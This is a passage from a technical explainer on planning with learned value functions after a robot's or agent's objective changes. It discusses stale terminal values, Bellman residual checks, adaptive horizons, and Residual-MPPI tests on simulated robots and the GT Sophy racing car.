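No data constrain the network's output outside the trained range. Suppose an operator requests 2 metres per second, but the output has levelled off for target speeds above 1. The terminal value would then favour plans that end at 1 metre per second, just as a stale value function would. The running costs would still favour 2, so the robot's behaviour would again depend on the balance between horizon and terminal value. Jordana and colleagues' robot arm had a similar problem when they turned the rod well beyond the orientations used in training.

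The value function also has to be accurate for the states the robot reaches. Morita and colleagues trained one version on smooth slopes and another on slopes with random bumps. When crossing a hill, the robot fell in 6 of 10 trials with the first version and in none with the second. With the first version, it had trouble where the slope changed, which training on smooth slopes had not prepared it for.

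In another test, the experimenters pushed the robot with a force of 40 newtons as it went downhill, which spun it around. Its training had not included recovering from a spin. With the same value function, the robot regained its balance and continued when the horizon was 0.4 seconds, but fell when it was 0.24 seconds. A longer horizon can therefore compensate for some gaps in training, at least when the recovery is short.

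An input such as g can describe only the objectives its designer thought of. The robot's g contains a speed, a turning rate and a slope, so it cannot express "keep the body low" or "use less energy". If an operator adds one of these to the running cost, V(s, g) remains stale with respect to the new term. TD-MPC2's task embeddings have the same limitation.

*TACTIC* makes its planning objective depend on an observation of the goal, such as the position the arm should reach in a maze. The operator can then change the goal without rewriting the cost function. Its maze trials were run with and without a learned terminal value, but they did not test a change to a new type of objective.

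A wider range of objectives takes more training. With ten values per setting, two settings give 100 combinations and six give a million. A network can estimate values between its examples, so it does not need to see every combination, but it does need examples throughout the range. Rajeswar and colleagues suggest *successor features* as a route to more adaptable critics. These instead predict future totals of chosen quantities, such as forward and sideways movement, so that a programmer can calculate a policy's value for any weighted sum of them.

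## What can be done without retraining the value function?

A programmer who can't retrain the value function can change how the planner works instead. The planner can look for states where the old values are wrong and plan further ahead there, or it can give the terminal value less weight. If the new reward adds a term to the old one, the old policy can help score plans. But the planner still can't account for the new reward beyond its horizon without simulating further ahead.

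### Checking the old values one step at a time

The *Bellman residual* compares the value of a state with what the next step delivers:

```
residual = r′ + γ V_old(s′) − V_old(s)
```

If V_old was accurate for the old reward r and the agent takes the old best action, then V_old(s) = r + γV_old(s′), and the residual reduces to r′ − r. The residual is therefore zero at every step whose own reward is unchanged, even if V_old is now badly wrong there because a later reward has changed.

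In the corridor, where the reward has moved from square 10 to square 0, the residual is zero on most squares whose values are wrong:

| Square | Error in value, D | Residual for the old action (right) | Residual for the best action under V_old and r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2 to 8 | −0.42 to 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.57 | −1 | −0.1 |

An operator who writes a new reward gains little from this check. Changing the reward from r to r′ changes the residual at each step by exactly r′ − r, which the operator can compute without a value function. The check is more useful to an agent that has to notice the change by itself.

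*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that a value function's error for a given policy is the discounted sum of the residuals the policy will encounter later. If the average size of the residual is 1 and γ is 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In the paper's experiments, which kept the reward fixed, the value functions with the smallest residuals did not have the smallest errors. If the recorded data omit a step that the policy would take later, the residual can be zero on every recorded step while the values are wrong.

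A better test is to simulate the old policy for a long time and add up the discounted residuals. From square 6, the old policy moves right for four steps, and the residuals sum to 0.9³ × (−1) = −0.729. This cancels V_old(6), which shows that the old route is now worthless, but the test still gives no information about square 0.

Some agents switch value functions when a residual is large. *Combined Model for Partially-Observable and Non-Observable Task Switching* (2019) describes an agent that keeps a separate value function for each task and moves to the next one when the residual on a real step crosses a threshold. The threshold starts at minus the goal reward, so reaching the old goal and getting no reward would trigger the switch. The corridor planner would never trigger it. It already plans with zero reward for entering square 10, so it stays on squares 7 to 9, where the residuals on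 its own moves lie between 0 and −0.19.

### Why several critics can agree on the wrong answer

Another common warning sign is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of value networks that start from different random weights. Like EfficientTDMPC's networks, they disagree more where data are sparse, but they can still agree on stale values because they all learned from the old reward.

The networks in an ensemble are likely to agree most on the old policy's usual routes, where plentiful data lead them to learn similar values. The old values are also high on these routes, which is where a new goal may make them most misleading. Adding more networks doesn't help, because they would still lack information about the new reward.

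### Letting the error decide how far to plan

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) describes an agent, AOP, that uses both signals to decide how much to plan. AOP runs MPPI with a terminal value from six value networks. It can plan up to 80 steps ahead and refine its plan up to eight times per action.

Before each action, AOP compares the networks' average value for states along its current plan with the return from simulating the rest of the plan and adding the terminal value. It sets its horizon at the furthest state where the squared difference exceeds 25. If the networks disagree strongly about the present state, it uses the full horizon. It also tends to stop refining a plan once another round brings little improvement.

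Lu and colleagues tested AOP on tasks that changed without warning and never reset the robot after a fall. The planner had an exact simulator with the current physics and reward, so only its learned parts were out of date after a change. Each time the target speed of a one-legged hopper changed, the error that AOP checks rose sharply, then declined as the agent learned. They note that this error is high in changing worlds, but the networks' disagreement is not.

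The table gives average reward per step. POLO is a planner with a fixed 80-step horizon and a learned terminal value. MPC-3 has the same horizon and number of refinement rounds as POLO but no terminal value, and MPC-8 has more rounds. TD3 is a learned policy that acts without planning.

| What changes | AOP | POLO | MPC-3 | MPC-8 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper's target speed | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.48 | −0.30 | −2.42 |
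| Mass of a humanoid's arm | 1.78 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Which joint of the Ant is disabled | 4.10 | 4.29 | 4.32 | 4.40 | 2.05 |
| Maze walls, with rare rewards | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.66 |

AOP used about 12 percent as many simulated steps as MPC-8, while POLO used 37.5 percent as many. So the main gain from choosing the horizon and number of rounds was less computation. On the first three tasks, POLO earned slightly more reward than AOP.

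The hopper is the clearest case of a changed objective. When Lu and colleagues gave the agents the target speed as an input, POLO scored 0.59, almost the same as without it. TD3 scored 0.40 with the input and −2.42 without it. An 80-step search with the correct reward apparently made up for most of the staleness in POLO's values, while TD3's policy, acting without search, could not compensate.

AOP's good result in the maze isn't evidence that its error check works. For tasks with rare rewards, Lu and colleagues set both thresholds to zero, which makes the agent use the full horizon at every step. AOP saved computation there only by stopping the refinement early.

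AOP also keeps training its value networks every few steps, so it needs the extra planning only until they adjust to the change. With frozen networks, the same errors would recur and the planner would have to keep using the longer search.

The check can also miss a change that lies beyond the full horizon. If the corridor agent could look at most three steps ahead, its plan from square 6 would end on square 9, and V_old(6) would match the simulated return exactly. AOP's rule would then shorten the horizon where the agent needs a longer one. With a full horizon of four or more, the simulated old policy would enter square 10 and receive no reward, which would reveal the error.

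### Giving the old terminal value less weight

A simpler remedy is to multiply the terminal value by a weight w between 0 and 1:

```
score = new running rewards + w × γ^H V_old(s_H)
```

Multiplying the stale term by a weight w below 1 shrinks it without any extra simulation. At γ = 0.9, a weight of 0.1 reduces it about as much as 22 more steps of lookahead would. In the version of the corridor where the old reward was 10, the agent on square 6 needed a horizon of 27 to turn left, but with w below 0.11, a horizon of 6 is enough.

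As before, though, no positive weight helps while the new goal is out of reach and only the old value separates the plans.

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) uses a different adjustment, a parameter λ that mixes estimates from every depth of the plan. At λ = 0, the planner uses only the learned value of the first action, and at λ = 1 it uses the ordinary score, with the terminal value at full weight. Between these settings, the weight on the running reward is multiplied by another factor of λ at each further step, so at λ = 0.5 the fifth reward counts one-sixteenth as much relative to the first as it normally would.

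This method was designed for the opposite problem, in which the model is inaccurate and the value function keeps improving, so it lowers λ as training proceeds. After a change of objective, a programmer would have to raise λ again. Even λ = 1 leaves the stale terminal value in place, so the planner needs a separate weight w to reduce it.

Dropping the terminal value (w = 0) removes the old goal from the score, but it also removes everything the old values contained about balance, momentum and dead ends. This information matters because a plan that matches the target speed now may leave the robot about to fall. Lu and colleagues found that, for the hopper, a planner without values ranked candidate plans poorly at short horizons and came close to the correct ranking only near the full 80 steps.

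A planner without a value function can also fail to recover from an unfamiliar situation. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) trained a vehicle to imitate expert driving, using a learned cost that is low when the driving resembles the expert's. Planning with only the cost improved at longer horizons. But many vehicles that started facing the wrong way drove around at random and never returned to the expert's route, because all the plans within reach had equally high costs. Planning with only the learned value improved quickly but was very unstable. The planner needed both the cost and the value to behave reasonably across different horizons.

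A planner with a short horizon may detect a coming constraint violation only when it can no longer avoid it. For example, a car may keep accelerating toward a forbidden zone until the zone comes within the horizon, and by then be too close to stop. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that short horizons often lead to such violations, and adds a safety value function to the planner to prevent them. However, that function is specific to one set of constraints, so adding a constraint requires a new function.

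Dropping the terminal value is reasonable when the new objective gives a reward at almost every step and any mistake shows up, or can still be undone, within the horizon. The excavator that followed paths with a 1.2-second lookahead met both conditions. A programmer can test this by simulating some candidate plans well past the normal horizon. If their ranking changes, the horizon is too short to drop the terminal value.

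### Using the old policy as a record of the old values

When a new reward is added to the old one, the old objective still applies, so the planner should keep what it knows about the old task. *Residual Q-Learning*, by Li, Tang and colleagues, shows how to do this with only the old policy, without the old reward or value function. Both can be unavailable when the policy was learned by imitating people, because nobody wrote down the reward those people were following.

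The method requires a *maximum-entropy* policy, one trained to earn reward while keeping its actions as random as it can afford. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the training method in Wang and colleagues' tests of the old critic, produces such policies. The optimal one chooses actions with probability

```
π_old(a | s) = exp( Q_old(s, a) / α ) / Z(s),     where  V_old(s) = α log Z(s)
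```

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q_old and V_old are "soft" values, which count future randomness as well as future reward. Taking logarithms, and writing Q_old as one reward plus the value of the next state, gives

```
α log π_old(a | s) = Q_old(s, a) − V_old(s) = r + γ V_old(s′) − V_old(s)
```

This is the Bellman residual again, with the old reward in place of the new one. It is strongly negative for actions that the old policy would have considered a mistake. Adding it up along a plan makes the values in the middle cancel:

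```
  r₀ + γV_old(s₁) − V_old(s₀)
+ γ × [ r₁ + γV_old(s₂) − V_old(s₁) ]
+ …
= r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H−1  +  γ^H V_old(s_H)  −  V_old(s₀)
```

V_old(s₀) is the same for every plan, so it does not affect which plan is chosen. The log-probabilities of the actions therefore contain the old running rewards and the old terminal value, although the planner was given neither.

Wang and colleagues built Residual-MPPI on this result. It proposes plans by adding noise to the old policy's actions, as Guided-MPPI and Valued-MPPI do, and scores each plan by

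```
sum over the horizon of  γ^t × [ r_R + ω′ log π_old(a_t | s_t) ]
```

where r_R is the add-on reward. The total objective is ωr + r_R, so the matching weight is ω′ = ωα. Since the true α may be unknown, Li and colleagues treat ω′ as a setting to tune.

At the matching weight, this score equals the full new reward inside the horizon plus ωγ^H V_old(s_H), minus a constant. That is the score of a planner that uses the old soft value as its terminal value. The equality holds only if the maximum-entropy policy is exactly optimal, planning uses the same γ as training, and the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics, the values cancel only on average.

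So the method still ignores any add-on reward beyond the horizon. Suppose the corridor keeps its old reward of 1 at square 10 and adds a reward of 2 at square 0, with α close to zero. From square 6, going left is best, worth 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.18 compared with 0.73 for going right. A three-step planner can't reach either end. The log-probability term gives no penalty for three steps right, but gives penalties of 0.139, 0.112 and 0.091 after discounting for three steps left. The planner therefore goes right, just as it would with V_old as its terminal value.

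### Simulating the old policy beyond the horizon

Li and colleagues' tree search partly fills this gap. It simulates the old policy from each leaf it reaches and sums the add-on rewards collected. Combined with the log-probabilities, this sum estimates how well the old policy would do from the leaf under the whole new objective.

Planning with such an estimate can work well. In Bertsekas's one-number system, a one-step planner that used the old policy's recalculated cost came within 0.3 percent of the optimum. But the estimate is too low wherever a better policy would take a detour to collect the add-on reward. In the corridor above, the old policy walks right from every leaf and never collects the 2, so the simulation adds nothing.

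Li and colleagues tried the search in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The old policy drove quickly and safely in any lane, and the add-on reward favoured the rightmost one. On a scale from 0 (leftmost) to 1 (rightmost), the car's average position moved from 0.46 to 0.96, while its reward for ordinary driving fell only from 44.7 to 42.7. A policy trained from the start on both rewards did about as well as the search on each. The search had a perfect model, and the car could earn the lane reward at every step, so the test hardly depended on what happened after the steps covered by the search tree.

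Their other algorithms train a *residual Q-function*, which is the Q-function for the full new objective minus ω times the old Q-function. This accounts for distant add-on rewards but requires new training.

### Why does Residual-MPPI beat a planner with the old critic?

If the two scores are equivalent, Residual-MPPI should do no better than Valued-MPPI, the planner that used the old critic as its terminal value. Yet Wang and colleagues found that it earned more total reward on all four simulated robots:

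| Robot | Tuned ω′ | Greedy-MPPI (add-on reward only) | Residual-MPPI | Valued-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0000001 | 1,940 | 1,936 | 1,761 |
| Swimmer | 0.0001 | −59 | −60 | −206 |
| Hopper | 0.0000002 | 7,367 | 7,363 | 7,244 |
| Ant | 0.01 | 6,104 | 6,847 | 6,437 |

One proposed explanation for the difference is that the old critic does not match the full new reward. That mismatch can't account for the difference at matching weights, because the log-probability term also leaves out future add-on reward.

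The tuned weight is a more likely reason. The total reward counts the old and added rewards equally, so ω is 1 and ω′ should equal α. For the ω′ tuned on HalfCheetah, α would have to be one ten-millionth, an extraordinarily low temperature for SAC. With a weight that small, the old objective has almost no effect on the score. Accordingly, Residual-MPPI performed almost exactly like Greedy-MPPI, which has no log-probability term, on three of the four robots.

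The log-probability term made a clear difference only on the Ant, whose added reward was for moving sideways. There, Residual-MPPI reached a sideways speed of 0.86, compared with 0.21 for Valued-MPPI, and lost little of the old reward. Raising ω′ brought the Ant closer to its old behaviour, and lowering it brought the results closer to Greedy-MPPI's. Valued-MPPI had no comparable setting because it kept the old reward and critic at full weight. Adding one would test whether the weight explains the gap.

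Errors in the critic may also contribute. A critic can overrate an unfamiliar action, and the planner will then favour it. SAC's policies draw their actions from a bell curve, whose logarithm falls steadily as an action moves away from the centre. The log-probability term therefore penalises departures from the old policy's action and has no false peaks. Residual-MPPI also stayed stable on the Hopper and the Ant as the number of samples increased, while Guided-MPPI got worse. That test did not include Valued-MPPI, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

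The discount factor is a third difference, but it should have had the opposite effect, making Residual-MPPI more biased toward the old task. The old policies learned with γ = 0.99, while the planners used 0.9, so the values in the middle of the sum no longer cancel completely. For a five-step plan at matching weights, the old values would then get a total weight of about 0.96, whereas Valued-MPPI gives its critic a weight of 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if it discounts in the usual way.

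Even on the Ant, Residual-MPPI moved sideways at only a fifth of the retrained policy's speed.

### Keeping a racing car on the track

Wang and colleagues also tested Residual-MPPI on GT Sophy 1.0, a program that has beaten the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy often drives over the grass at the edge of the track, which works in the game but would be dangerous in a real car. The add-on reward was a large penalty for leaving the course.

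The experimenters had GT Sophy's policy but not its critic, so they could not run Valued-MPPI. They trained a model of the car on about 2,000 laps of driving. The planner looked 15 steps ahead, or 1.5 seconds, and compared 500 plans for each command. In a second version, they updated the model with about 100 laps driven by the planner itself. The table gives averages over 30 laps:

| Controller | Lap time (seconds) | Off-course steps per lap |
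|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy alone | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, updated model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual-SAC, trained for 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

Residual-MPPI removed 90 percent of the off-course steps and made the lap about 5 percent slower. In the remaining violations, the car only slightly touched the edge. Residual-SAC, which learns a residual Q-function by further training, stayed on the track almost perfectly but drove very cautiously. After 2,000 laps of training, it still could not finish a lap.

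None of the planners without the log-probability term finished a lap either. Greedy-MPPI and Guided-MPPI, which plans with the old reward and the penalty but no terminal value, both went off the track at the first corner. An add-on penalty alone does not reward good driving, and Wang and colleagues point out that a car standing still would satisfy it perfectly. With the old policy's log-probabilities, the planner can account for when a skilled driver would brake, which matters for corners more than 1.5 seconds away.

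This makes the racing test better evidence for the method than most of the robot results, where Greedy-MPPI did just as well. The weight ω′ was 3, so the old policy had a real influence on the score. When Wang and colleagues made the weight too small, laps got slower and off-course steps increased.

Part of the remaining error came from the car model. Training the model to predict one step at a time instead of several raised the number of off-course steps from 9.0 to 13.2. Residual-MPPI still worked well after a moderate change to the car. With softer tyres, which neither the policy nor the model had trained on, it left the course for 8.3 steps per lap, compared with 131.5 for GT Sophy.

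The task also suited a planner that can't account for add-on rewards beyond its horizon. GT Sophy already stayed on the track most of the time, and the planner could usually correct its line once the track edge came within that horizon. A penalty that required a different choice ten seconds earlier, such as one for exceeding a limit on total tyre wear, would be much harder to avoid.

### Where the method stops working

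Old log-probabilities are useful only where the old policy performs well. Li and colleagues warn that an add-on reward can lead the agent into situations where the policy has little experience, and its log-probabilities there may no longer indicate good behaviour on the old task. They suggest that the add-on reward also include some obvious requirements of the old task, such as avoiding collisions.

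Training a value function for the add-on reward alone and adding it to the old one does not reliably fix the blind spot, because each function estimates the return of an agent that pursues only that function's reward. In the corridor with rewards at both ends, the sum would count both rewards, even though the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. Li and colleagues tested a policy based on this kind of sum in a parking task where the car also had to avoid touching the lines of the parking space. This policy parked successfully less often than the old policy, and it touched the lines much more often than the policy trained with a residual Q-function.

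A programmer could also try to disguise a full replacement as an add-on reward, by setting ω = 1 and r_R = r′ − r. The added reward would then cancel the old one at every step inside the horizon. But the log-probabilities also bring in the old terminal value, which nothing cancels:

```
sum of γ^t × [ (r′ − r) + α log π_old ]  =  new running rewards + γ^H V_old(s_H) − V_old(s₀)
```

Except for its final constant, this is the same stale score that sent the corridor agent the wrong way. Lowering ω′ reduces the old goal's influence, but at ω′ = 0 the planner has no terminal value.
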